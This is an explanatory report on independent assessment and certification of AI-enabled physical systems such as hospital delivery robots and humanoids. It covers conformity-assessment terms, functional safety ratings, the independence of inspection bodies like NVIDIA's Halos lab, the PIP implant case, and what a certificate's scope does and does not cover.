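# Third-party trustworthiness assessment of AI-enabled physical systems: what an independent evaluation covers and what it cannot show

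## What is being assessed and what kinds of assessment exist

Third-party trustworthiness assessment is the evaluation of a product against stated requirements by someone independent of both the company that makes it and the people who want to use it. Outside assessors have long examined lifts, boilers and industrial machines in this way, and they now also assess AI-enabled physical systems. These are machines that sense and act in the physical world and whose behaviour depends partly on learned software. Examples include delivery robots, self-driving vehicles and humanoids on factory floors. In this report, the maker is the company that develops such a machine and is responsible for it on the market, and the assessor is the person or body that evaluates it. Buyers usually see only the resulting certificate or report, and they can easily read too much into it because an assessment can cover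 a whole machine, one circuit inside it, or the way the maker keeps its records.

A public hospital might use a wheeled robot to carry meals and linen. The robot shares the corridors with patients, visitors and staff pushing beds, and it rides the lifts alone. Its body has a chassis, wheels, a cargo box and edges that can bruise a shin. Its power system consists of a battery, charger and motors. People wrote its conventional control programs line by line, for instance to turn a speed command into motor current or to send the robot home when the battery runs low. Its safety functions are those whose failure would directly raise the risk of harm. These are the emergency-stop button and a laser scanner that halts the robot when anything enters the zone in front of it. Its learned components, usually neural networks, get their behaviour from training on data. One labels camera images as person,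 bed or door, and another picks a path through a crowd.

Engineers at Siemens made a similar division on a real machine, a small humanoid in a factory cell. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) equipped the cell with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety-rated controller, and could assess that chain with established methods. They left the robot's own laser-based obstacle stop out of the safety argument because nobody had established its failure figures or its independence from the rest of the robot. The controller that keeps the humanoid upright had no safety rating. A buyer could learn nothing about the obstacle stop or the balance controller from a statement about the light curtain.

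*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots with learned software, treats trustworthiness as a property of the whole deployed system, because components that each pass their own checks can rest on incompatible assumptions. In the hospital, for example, the scanner zone might be sized for a robot moving at 0.8 metres per second, and somebody might later allow the path planner to go at 1.2.

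### Testing, inspection, audit, certification, accreditation

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by ISO and IEC, two bodies that set international technical standards. The umbrella term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that an object fulfils specified requirements. The object can be a product, design, process, person or organisation. A specified requirement is any stated need or expectation, whether detailed or general.

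Testing means determining one or more characteristics of the object by a set procedure. For the hospital robot, a laboratory might drive it into a force gauge and report the peak force in newtons. Fraunhofer IPA's *Leitfaden Sicherheit Humanoider Roboter* (2025), a German guide to humanoid safety, reports such measurements for the same model of humanoid that the Siemens engineers used. The testers ran each scenario at least three times and averaged the peaks. A downward swing of the hand at normal speed gave about 190 newtons, which is below the 220 newtons that the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 lists as the pain threshold for the abdomen. The same swing in half the time gave about 500 newtons. A force figure is therefore of little use without the speed of the movement, and deciding whether the force is acceptable is a separate judgement.

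In an inspection, an inspector examines the object and determines whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirement is general. An inspector of the hospital robot would report on the unit as installed, for example that the emergency-stop button is within reach from both sides, no cargo flap blocks the scanner, and the software version matches the paperwork.

In an audit, the assessor gathers information and evaluates it objectively against requirements fixed beforehand. An audit can cover products, processes or management systems, and the last two are often of most interest for learned software. For example, an auditor of the robot's maker might ask who approves a retrained network before its release to hospitals, check the files for the last ten releases, and report any that lack a signature.

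Certification is a third party's statement that the object fulfils the requirements, issued after a review of the evidence and a decision. The robot's certificate would name the model, the requirements and the scope. If the maker issues the same statement, it is called a declaration. According to ISO/IEC, such a statement does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

Accreditation concerns the assessor and never the robot. European Accreditation gives the definition in EU law: a national accreditation body attests that an assessment body meets the applicable standards for a specific activity. Here it would produce a document confirming that the laboratory is competent to measure contact forces by a listed method. A maker who advertises an "accredited robot" has mixed the two up. (How far an assessor must stand from the maker to count as a third party has rules of its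 own.)

### Trustworthiness and its neighbours

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". "Verifiable" covers both what one can measure and what one can demonstrate by objective evidence. An assessor works from stated requirements, but stakeholders also have many expectations that nobody has stated. For example, a blind visitor may reasonably expect a robot to give way to a guide dog. If no requirement mentions dogs, even a flawless assessment may not check whether the robot does so.

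Trust is a person's attitude toward a system. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from the system's trustworthiness, which the paper treats as the result of an objective assessment against appropriate standards. People can trust a system more or less than its trustworthiness warrants. One visitor may step in front of a robot because it has stopped for people all week, while another takes the stairs to avoid a robot with an excellent record. A product assessor can evaluate only the robot's trustworthiness.

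Safety is one property within trustworthiness. A hospital delivery robot that stays in its charging bay all day endangers hardly anyone, but it also fails to deliver the patients' lunches. Nor is the delivery completion rate enough to measure trustworthiness, since it includes runs on which the robot shoved past somebody.

Compliance, in ordinary use, means obeying a rule, often a legal one. ISO/IEC deliberately leave the concept out of their conformity vocabulary. Meeting requirements does not guarantee safety, as Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, using two requirements for an automated car. One requires the car to get into the correct lane for an upcoming turn. The other forbids it to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could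 meet the first requirement and cause a crash doing so. Safety requirements have to come from an analysis of harm, including harm a system can do while working as intended.

ISO/IEC list fifteen characteristics as examples of what trustworthiness may include. The table briefly defines each one and gives the kind of evidence it would require for the hospital robot. The sorting in the last column is approximate.

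| Property | Meaning | Main evidence on the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | closeness of results to true values | measurement: position error against surveyed points |
| Availability | usable on demand | measurement: share of calls the robot answers |
| Reliability | performs without failure for a given time in given conditions | measurement over many hours, plus repair logs |
| Robustness | keeps its performance in a variety of circumstances | measurement: repeat runs in glare, on wet floors, in crowds |
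| Resilience | keeps functioning through change, degrades gracefully | measurement: unplug a sensor and watch |
| Controllability | a human or other outside agent can intervene | measurement: time from button press to standstill |
| Usability | specified users reach their goals effectively and with satisfaction | trials with nurses and porters |
| Safety | does not endanger life, health, property or environment under defined conditions | both: stopping distance and contact force; hazard analysis and design files |
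| Security | resists intentional unauthorised acts | both: attempted break-ins; records of updates and access keys |
| Integrity | data and system remain accurate, complete and free of unauthorised changes | both: comparison of installed files with the released version; change records |
| Authenticity | a thing is what it claims to be | both: signature checks on updates; supplier records |
| Privacy | freedom from intrusion into private life | mostly records: what the cameras store, and for how long |
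| Quality | degree to which characteristics fulfil requirements | mostly records |
| Transparency | open, clear and accessible information | records: manuals, published limits |
| Accountability | somebody is answerable for actions and decisions | records: contracts, event logs, named roles |

That vocabulary takes its definition of robustness from an AI standard that required a system to keep its performance under "any" circumstances, which no laboratory could fully test. ISO/IEC replaced "any" with "a variety of".

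Other lists differ. Chance and colleagues collected several, including five facets for trustworthy software (safety, reliability, availability, resilience, security), a set of ethical principles that includes doing good and being fair, and an argument that everything rests on reliability and accuracy. The word "trustworthy" on a certificate therefore has no fixed meaning unless the certificate names the list it uses. Research attention is also uneven. Most of the 121 studies reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) concerned physical safety, and noticeably fewer addressed cybersecurity and standards.

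### How assessors rated safety-related control before machine learning

Functional safety has a mature method for assessing the stop button and the scanner. IEC (2022) describes functional safety as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a handbook from the German statutory accident insurers, explains the method for machinery.

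The designers first analyse the hazards, decide which ones the control system must reduce, and specify each safety function in writing before building it. The specification states what triggers the function, what the machine then does and how fast, when it may restart, and what happens if the power fails. For the hospital robot, an entry might read, "If the scanner detects an object within 0.8 metres while the robot is moving, cut drive power and stop within 0.4 metres." Someone, ideally from outside the project, then checks that the specification is complete, correct, understandable and free of contradictions.

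How dependable each safety function must be depends on whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people are exposed to the hazard often or for long, and whether they could get out of the way. A paper-cutting guillotine rates worst on all three, so its safety functions need the highest level of dependability. A slow robot that people can step away from needs a lower level.

Engineers then deal with two kinds of failure. Random hardware failures come from wear and physical degradation, such as when a relay contact welds shut or a chip stops working. Nobody can predict an individual failure, but manufacturers know the average rates, and engineers can use them in calculations. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a wrong dimension, a software bug or a safety function missing from the specification. Every copy of the product contains the mistake and can fail whenever the conditions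 that trigger it recur. There is no useful average rate for a bug, so engineers guard against bugs with reviews, tests and development rules that get stricter as the required level rises.

Two scales express the result. The Performance Level (PL) of the machinery standard ISO 13849 runs from a to e. The Safety Integrity Level (SIL) of IEC 61508, the general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems, runs from 1 to 4, though machinery does not use level 4. Both quantify dangerous failures, which can lead to harm rather than only stop the work. DGUV matches the two scales as follows.

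| PL | Average probability of a dangerous failure per hour | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | 3 |

PL d thus allows somewhere between one dangerous failure in a million hours and one in ten million, or roughly one per 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running. That sounds like never. But for a fleet of 1,000 robots running round the clock it means one such failure somewhere every six weeks to fourteen months. (A failure is not yet an accident. Somebody has to need the stop while it is broken.)

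The hourly figure is the sum of the figures for each part. In a Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues cite, the logic stage of an emergency stop contributes 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour: 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the processor, 1 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. Sensors and power switches add to the total. Designers lower it by using longer-lived parts, a second channel so that one can still cut the power if the other fails, and self-tests that catch faults early. They also have to guard against a single cause, such as overheating, disabling both channels at once.

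A low failure rate alone is not enough for a safety integrity level (SIL), because the rules against systematic failure also apply. A SIL belongs to a safety function, so the phrase "a SIL 2 robot" is misleading. The robot may have a SIL 2 emergency stop and a path planner with no rating.

The method's weak point has always been the specification it starts from. The IEC reproduces a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems, which attributed 44% primarily to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, and 20% to changes after commissioning. These were conventional systems, which engineers could in principle have specified completely.

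### Why a learned component does not fit

Nobody can write a complete specification for the hospital robot's camera network. Its developers documented the training program, the layout of the network and the score that training improves, and they gathered thousands of labelled images. But they did not specify what the network should answer for a child crouching behind a linen trolley, or for a patient under a blanket on a stretcher. If engineers could state in rules which patterns of pixels make up a person, they would have programmed the rules and skipped the training. The labelled images stand in for the specification, so a check for completeness has very little to compare against.

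Conventional software has no wear-related failure rate either, as Khlaaf points out, so missing statistics are only part of the problem. In conventional software, an assessor can trace a requirement to the lines of code that implement it, and then to the tests of those lines. In a trained network, numerical weights take the place of that code, and the developers never assigned any of them to a requirement. Methods for examining networks exist, but they do not provide that traceability.

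One response is to give the network a failure rate anyway. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for an image detector in an emergency braking system, treating each missed image as a random event with a constant probability. The paper also acknowledges that the detector is deterministic and fails systematically, so the same image always gets the same answer. This can greatly change the system's failure rate. Suppose, with invented figures, that the detector misses one image in ten and the system brakes when at least three of five images show an obstacle. If the misses are independent, as failures of separate relays largely are, the system fails to brake 0.9% of the time. If the five images are nearly identical, as successive frames of a motionless patient would be, the detector tends to catch or miss them all, and the figure rises towards 10%.

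*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) holds that conventional functional safety standards have traditionally failed to address the distinctive features of machine-learned software. According to Chance and colleagues, the problem is that most ways of setting requirements assume developers can state them completely and precisely before operation begins. A robot that kept learning in the hospital would make that assumption even harder to meet.

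A maker can still set requirements for the machine as a whole. For example, it can promise that the robot will stop short of a standing adult at up to 1 metre per second, on dry floors, in corridors above a given light level, and an assessor can test that. Khlaaf recommends tying risk assessment to such operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks, users and circumstances for which the maker declares the system fit. A promise limited to standing adults doesn't cover a crouching child unless someone adds that case.

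## Who counts as an independent assessor

Three engineers might each write a report on a hospital's delivery robot. One works for the maker, another for the hospital, and the third for a testing company that neither builds such robots nor plans to use one. ISO/IEC call the maker's report a first-party assessment, the hospital's a second-party assessment because the hospital has a user interest in the robot, and the testing company's a third-party assessment.

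These definitions depend on who controls the assessment. If the maker hires an outside consultant and directs the work, it is still a first-party assessment. User interest is also broad, and ISO/IEC's examples include consumer advocacy organisations and regulators that implement product law. Second-party work is therefore not necessarily weak. The hospital's engineer has better reasons than most people to look for faults, although a hospital that has already announced its robot may be less keen to find them.

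ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. Neither definition covers who pays for the assessment. An inspector can have either quality without the other. For example, an inspector employed by the manufacturer can be impartial but not independent.

### Inspection bodies of type A, B and C

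ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for organisations that carry out inspections. Its 2012 edition sorts them into three types, which ISO/IEC described as "essentially a measure of their independence". The table follows PJLA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2012-Inspection Body Working Document* (2016), a checklist from an American accreditation body.

| Type | Party | Position | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
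| A | third | independent of the parties involved | outside clients |
| B | first or second | a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that designs, makes, supplies, installs, uses or maintains the items | its parent organisation only |
| C | first or second | an identifiable but not necessarily separate part of such an organisation | its parent, others, or both |

A robot maker's inspection department would be type B if it inspected only for its own company, and type C if it also sold inspections to other robot makers.

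ILAC's *Application of ISO/IEC 17020:2012 for the Accreditation of Inspection Bodies* (2020), guidance from an international association of accreditation bodies, treats the central requirements for type A as either met or not met. An inspection body that also makes the items it inspects cannot compensate with internal controls. It has to give up one of the two activities or accept another type. European Accreditation applied this to an inspection body inside a company that supplied gas cylinders. Because the company had an interest in its cylinders passing, the inspection body could be type B or C but not A.

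ISO and IEC published the third edition of the standard in March 2026. It has only type A and "type non-A" bodies, a simplification that ISO (2026) expects to reduce ambiguity. Under the new conditions, described in *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026) by the Australian accreditation body NATA, a type A body and its staff may not design, manufacture, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the inspected items or similar competing ones. The body may not belong to a company that does any of these things, and it may share owners or board appointees with such a company only if they cannot influence the outcome.

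Every other body is type non-A and has to keep inspection adequately separate from its other work. A person may not inspect an item they designed unless the rules of the inspection scheme explicitly allow it and the results do not suffer. The change loses some information, because B meant that the body worked only for its parent, whereas "non-A" covers both the in-house department and the one that sells inspections to others. The old letters will stay in use for a while, because accreditation to the 2012 edition is valid until 27 March 2029, according to UKAS, the British accreditation body.

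### NVIDIA's inspection lab

The chip company NVIDIA sells computing platforms for vehicles and robots, along with a safety system called Halos. Its Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab inspects products that partner companies build to work with them. ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited the lab in January 2025 and extended the accreditation to robots and farm machines that June. ANAB (2025) listed humanoids, autonomous forklifts and autonomous surgery among the possible applications, and quoted NVIDIA's vice president of industry safety, Riccardo Mariani, on "rigorous, independent evaluation". ANSI's announcement *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) had "Advancing Independent Assurance" in its headline.

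ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) classifies the lab differently, listing NVIDIA as a "Type C (second party) body" in a scope last updated on 6 June 2025. The first scope, from January 2025, had the same classification. The June 2025 version expires on 2 January 2027, and no newer version had been found by early December 2026.

The scope covers eleven fields of inspection, all carried out by reviewing documentation. In nine of them, the lab checks products against NVIDIA's own requirements, which NVIDIA based on public standards. For robots, these requirements come from an NVIDIA application note based on IEC 61508 and ISO 13849, the functional safety standards behind the SIL and PL scales. In the other two fields, the lab directly applies standards on AI in safety-related functions and six United Nations vehicle regulations. The scope does not accredit the lab to run physical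 tests, such as measuring a robot's contact force with a force gauge. Reviewing documents does not make an assessor less independent, and outside certifiers such as UL Solutions do it too.

NVIDIA could not be a type A body for this work because it supplies the platform that the inspected product has to work with, and each partner product that passes makes the platform more attractive to buyers. "Second party" also fits a little awkwardly, since NVIDIA is not looking to buy delivery robots. When the inspectors check whether a partner has correctly built in an NVIDIA chip, they are partly checking how their employer's own product is used, which is close to first-party work. Under the 2026 edition, the lab would just be classed as non-A.

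The announcement was partly right. ANSI describes the accreditation as independent verification that the lab meets international requirements for competence, consistency and impartiality. The standard requires every type of inspection body to be impartial. ANAB is a separate organisation from NVIDIA, but it examined the lab, not the robots.

NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* explains that the company's safety and regulatory experts review a product's design and documents, and that final certification by an outside agency "remains a separate assessment". NVIDIA's lab shares its checklists with the partner at a kickoff meeting, holds a series of audits that each end with a list of open points, and issues a report that the partner can take to an outside certifier. This arrangement is legitimate, and European Accreditation's *Question 32.7 Other standards* confirms that a certifier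 may draw on inspections by type B or C bodies. NVIDIA's engineers also probably know better than any outsider how someone might misuse an NVIDIA chip.

The reply is convincing for the lab as a preparatory service, but less convincing for the label "Halos Certified", because in the ISO/IEC vocabulary only a third party certifies. NVIDIA also refers to a list of outside agencies that recognise the lab's certificate. A buyer would need to know how much of the lab's work such an agency repeats rather than accepts as it stands, because the final certificate is independent only to the extent that the agency checked the evidence itself.

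### From independence to credibility

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) draws on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". When careful and careless makers use the same marketing language, buyers cannot tell their products apart, so they discount every claim equally. The careful maker then cannot charge more for its safety work and has less reason to do it. An outside assessor can fix this if buyers have good reason to believe the assessor. They have that reason only if the assessor is competent, has no stake in the result, has access to what matters, and is free to report what it finds.

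Outsiders are most likely to fall short on competence. The 2026 edition of the inspection standard requires inspectors to know, as far as the job demands, how makers build the product, how people use it and what defects can occur. Most of the people who know these things about a new humanoid work for its maker or the maker's suppliers. ILAC allows inspectors to keep up their skills in rare inspections through "dummy inspections" or work on similar products. That is sensible for an unusual boiler, but a new learned balance controller has few similar products. Accreditation helps somewhat, because it covers only listed activities and a buyer can check the list. It also helps to have specialists like NVIDIA's examine the chip and an outsider examine the finished machine.

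The assessor should also have no stake in the result, but the maker normally chooses the assessor and pays the fee, which doesn't disqualify the assessor as a third party. According to NATA, the inspection standard prohibits an inspection body from letting commercial or financial pressure compromise its impartiality, and from paying inspectors in a way that influences results. PJLA's checklist names finances, contracts, marketing and commissions for referring new clients as possible threats. These rules forbid a bonus for each robot that passes, but the assessor will still want to be hired again, and a maker who expects trouble from one assessor can look for a more accommodating one.

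A large assessor has reasons not to favour a client for the sake of repeat business. Losing its accreditation or reputation would hurt it more than losing one client. The 2026 edition also requires an inspection body to analyse its potential liabilities and hold insurance or reserves to match, so a bad inspection can cost it money. Whether these risks outweigh the incentive to keep clients probably depends on how often anyone discovers a bad inspection, which may take years when failures are rare. Changing who pays creates other problems. If the hospital pays for and directs the work, the assessment becomes second-party. A common fund, with a regulator assigning the assessors, would break the link between fee and result, but somebody would have to run it, and makers could no longer choose a specialist they consider competent.

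Access is harder to judge from outside than ownership or fees. A competent, disinterested assessor may still see only the files that the maker selected. For a learned component, the relevant material may include training data, failed test runs and incident logs, all of which sit on the maker's computers. Full access has a real drawback, because an assessor who spends months in the maker's offices may start to see the product as the maker does, but an assessor without access is of little use.

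Finally, the assessor has to be free to report bad news, but the inspection standard mostly protects the client. The inspection body must keep what it learns confidential unless the client publishes it or agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure. A robot could therefore fail an inspection without the hospital ever hearing of it. Makers have an understandable reason to insist on confidentiality. As Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out, a company that documents its product's weaknesses gives regulators, plaintiffs and competitors a guide to them, while a rival that stays silent does not take that risk. A narrower duty of confidentiality would avoid most of the difficulty. The assessor could publish the refusal, the product version and the requirement it failed, and keep the design files secret.

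A dependent assessor can still be right. NVIDIA's inspectors, for example, may well be right about every product they have passed. But a reader who cannot check a report cannot tell whether the inspector's stake in the result affected it, so independence removes one reason for doubt.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. Its assessor, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, was a third party by any ordinary definition. It was also a notified body, meaning an EU member state had designated it to carry out assessments required by EU product law. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system for designing, manufacturing and checking the implants, and had examined the design file. The approved design specified medical-grade silicone gel, but PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. By the time French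 inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

The Court of Justice of the European Union described the assessor's work in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between November 1998 and November 2008. In that time it never inspected the company's business records or ordered an examination of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel.

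The Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or go through business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also found that the notified body was involved to protect the patients who received the device. National law determined whether those patients could claim damages from the notified body.

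National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017. In France, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the Court of Cassation, the country's highest civil court, overturned that judgment in October 2018. It sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal, which found in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. The company has always maintained that PIP deceived it, and PIP's staff did hide the industrial silicone before the announced visits.

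TÜV Rheinland's failure can be explained without assuming that the fee PIP paid, like any other client, influenced its judgment. The law at the time allowed notified bodies to arrive unannounced and carry out tests, but TÜV Rheinland did not use this right of access. Even an honest assessor who checks a quality system through announced visits may learn only that it looks good on the day. The EU's 2017 medical device rules closed much of this gap by requiring unannounced audits at least once every five years, with tests on product samples.

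A robot maker could do the same thing with software. The assessor might approve one version of a camera network, and the maker might later ship a cheaper version that runs on a weaker chip. The release records would still look perfect. To notice the switch, the assessor would have to take a robot from the warehouse or a hospital corridor and compare its files with the approved ones.

### Proposals for governing assessors

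The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025, under a government that has since left office. The roadmap reported that over 524 companies sold AI assurance in the UK, contributing about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, and that third-party firms made up a relatively small part of that market. Its proposals included a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, work on what information assessors need from their clients, and an £11 million innovation fund. These address assessors' competence and access to information fairly directly. A voluntary code does less about fees, because an assessor who signs it can still depend on the same client for next year's income.

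Papakonstantinou and colleagues would go further and require the certifier to be an institution with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. They also want public-interest governance, openness about methods and conflicts, independent oversight, and regular checks on whether different certifiers reach consistent results, because certifiers can themselves fall under industry influence. The consistency checks seem especially useful against makers who shop around for a lenient certifier. If two assessors examine the same robot and only one passes it, somebody should have to explain why. These proposals do not settle who pays, though, and an institution with no ties to industry may struggle to recruit people who understand the product.

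One of the three objections to certification that the paper considers is that companies lack the necessary measurements. Papakonstantinou and colleagues reply that leading AI developers already keep evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records, so the task is to standardise and verify them, with an entry tier that requires little more. This reply is more convincing for a large AI laboratory than for a robotics company with forty employees. PIP also shows the risk of relying on a company's existing records, so verification must involve more than checking that they exist.

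The paper accepts the legal objection that binding regulation has more authority than a voluntary certificate. In its account, law sets the minimum, standards turn it into technical requirements, and certifiers check products against the standards. Certification can also start while legislation is pending. The paper's example is a Connecticut law of June 2026 that creates a pilot programme for "Independent Verification Organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems against goals set by the state.

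The remaining objection is that buyers may not care enough and will choose on price or convenience. The paper largely concedes this and concludes that certificates must be part of purchasing rules, insurance pricing and regulation. It cites SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customer data, which became close to compulsory once large customers started demanding it from suppliers. A hospital group could likewise demand certificates for delivery robots, and could also require each bidder to disclose who paid the assessor and whether another assessor had refused the product.

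*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the American advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, sorts existing proposals by who would do the assessing. Some would rely on competing private organisations, some on a single testing body or a government office that approves systems before release, and some on outside assessors placed inside AI companies. With a single body, companies could not shop around for an assessor, but nobody would be left to catch that body's mistakes. Assessors inside a company would see more but might find it harder to stay detached.

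Even a fully independent auditor can be asked to examine too little. The group warns that a badly designed auditing system could protect AI companies more than people, and cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

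## What a certificate covers

The scope of a certificate defines what the assessor examined and how. It has seven elements: the object, its version, the intended use, the operating conditions, the requirements, the method and the date. An invented certificate for the hospital's delivery robot, with all seven in place, might read:

> This certificate covers the H2 delivery robot with software 4.1 when it carries meals and linen in hospital corridors on dry, level floors at up to 1 metre per second. For this use, the robot met the stopping-distance and contact-force limits of standard X in laboratory tests completed on 3 March 2026.

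In a sales brochure, the maker can easily shorten the assessor's finding to "certified to standard X". Each detail left out makes the claim broader than the finding.

A certificate may cover only part of the product a buyer receives. Under the *Service Terms* (2026) for AI safety certificates from UL Solutions, an American testing and certification company, a certificate for a piece of software does not extend to a product that contains it. If a robot's maker built in a certified camera network, the robot itself would still have no certificate. Industrial robot arms raise a similar problem because buyers add parts to them. The current safety standard for such arms, ISO 10218-1, treats the robot as an incomplete machine, according to ISO's *Robotics* (2025). A buyer can later add a hazard, such as a knife, to an arm that met every requirement when it left the factory.

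A robot can also keep its model name for years while its software changes every month. SGS, a Swiss testing company, identifies the arms of the Chinese maker Fairino by payload and reach. The FR3 carries 3 kilograms and reaches 622 millimetres. These figures describe an arm fairly well, because the harm it can do depends heavily on its size and strength. They would not be enough to identify a robot with a learned component, whose behaviour can change while its dimensions stay the same. For the hospital robot, the version would have to include the camera network's trained weights and the settings that control how the robot uses the network's output. Suppose the robot stops when the network is at least 50% confident that it sees a person. If the maker raises this threshold to 70% because nurses complain about needless stops, the robot will stop for fewer people even though the network has not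 changed.

ISO 10218-1 also shows why the intended use matters. It applies to industrial environments and excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public. If a hospital bought a certified arm and had it hand out medicine at a counter, the standard would not apply to that job, even though the machine was the same.

The operating conditions can matter just as much. Suppose tyre grip limits how hard the delivery robot can brake. From 1 metre per second, it needs about 10 centimetres to stop on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, and about 34 centimetres on a wet, mopped floor with a coefficient of 0.15. If the maker's summary leaves out the word "dry", the ward has no reason to keep the robot out of a corridor while the cleaners are at work.

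A certificate may cover only some of the requirements in a law or standard. For example, SGS's Italian branch issued an *Attestato di verifica volontaria di conformità*, a voluntary verification, for robot arms made by the Chinese company Dobot. It refers to the health and safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive "as listed". A buyer therefore needs the list, because "verified against the Machinery Directive" could mean most of the requirements or a handful.

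The *Attestation Certificate of Machinery and Electromagnetic Compatibility and Low Voltage Directives* (2021) from UDEM, a Turkish certifier, is based on an audit and an inspection of the maker's technical file. SGS verified the power supply inside Fairino's arms by testing samples in its laboratory. Reading the file can reveal that the hazard analysis is missing, which no test of a power supply would, but it won't reveal that the units in the warehouse differ from the drawings.

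Finally, certificates go out of date. UDEM's expired on 23 March 2026, five years after the assessment, but a copy on a sales website still looks the same. SGS addresses this by making its certification of Fairino's arms valid only while they appear in its online directory, so checking the directory is safer than trusting a PDF.

### Product, component and process

Fairino has certificates for a product, a component and a process. The SGS certificate with the payload figures covers a range of six robot arms. The power supply verification is based on a standard for electronic equipment such as computers and televisions, and does not cover how the arm moves. The third document, which Fairino (2025) publishes with its manuals, certifies a process under ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Its scope is "Production of collaborative robot", with no mention of design, so a buyer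 cannot conclude that the auditors examined how Fairino designs its arms or writes their software.

A component certificate is mainly useful to the engineers who build the component into something larger. They can rely on its ratings, but they still have to install it correctly. A process certificate has a wider reach because it applies to how a company will develop future products, though it covers none of them individually. UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026) for certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI within an organisation, state that certification does not guarantee the "safety, legality, or performance of any specific AI system". UL Solutions may still ask for risk assessments, validation records and the origin of the training data, so the audit can go well beyond checking that a policy exists.

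Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2023) for functional safety, a certificate for a safety component lasts five years without repeat checks, while a certificate for a company's safety management lasts three years and requires a yearly audit. The terms presumably differ because a circuit design stays the same until someone changes it, whereas an organisation's habits can slip without anyone deciding to change them.

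UL Solutions' AI safety certificates cover products but follow the schedule for process certificates, with three years of validity and yearly surveillance. The surveillance is meant to confirm that the maker has adequate procedures for keeping the product in conformity. Checking procedures is a sensible use of an auditor's time if the software changes often, but it also means that a buyer in the third year depends quite heavily on those procedures, even though the certificate is for the product.

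### UL 3115 and the Qcells energy system

UL Solutions issues its AI safety certificates under UL 3115, the Outline of Investigation for Safety of AI-Based Products, which it published on 31 October 2025. An outline of investigation is a set of criteria that the company develops for new technologies that have no established UL standard (UL Solutions, 2025). UL 3115 was still an outline of investigation in July 2026, when the company presented it at a forum in Seoul (UL Solutions, *What It Takes to Build Trustworthy AI in a Rapidly Changing World*, 2026).

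In the interview *Building Trust in AI* (UL Solutions, 2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, points out that an outline can change quickly. This is an advantage in AI, but it also means that two certificates issued a year apart may be based on different versions of the outline. UL Solutions both writes the requirements and judges products against them, as NVIDIA's lab does in most of its fields, but unlike NVIDIA, it does not sell a platform that the products have to work with.

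At the launch, the company said its assessments would focus on robustness, reliability, transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness, safety, security and freedom from bias. UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* arranges the subject matter under three headings:

- Technical: robustness and reliability, risk management, quality management, and functional safety that relies on AI.
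- Ethical: fairness and bias, data privacy and protection.
- Governance: data collection and analysis, documentation and reporting, life cycle management.

Human control and oversight come under both the ethical and governance headings, and transparency and explainability under all three.

UL 3115 is a "horizontal" document, which means it applies to many types of product, and UL Solutions intends it for use alongside standards for each type. The company's examples range from AI-based safety functions in circuit breakers to customer service chatbots. Robustness might mean cutting the current in time during an unusual fault for a circuit breaker, and not being talked into a refund by a customer for a chatbot. A buyer therefore learns little from the mark alone and needs to know the intended use and the boundaries of the evaluation, which UL Solutions establishes at the start of each project.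 UL Solutions also offers UL 3115 for robots in *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation*. A hospital robot with such a certificate would still need an assessment of its battery, edges and brakes under another standard.

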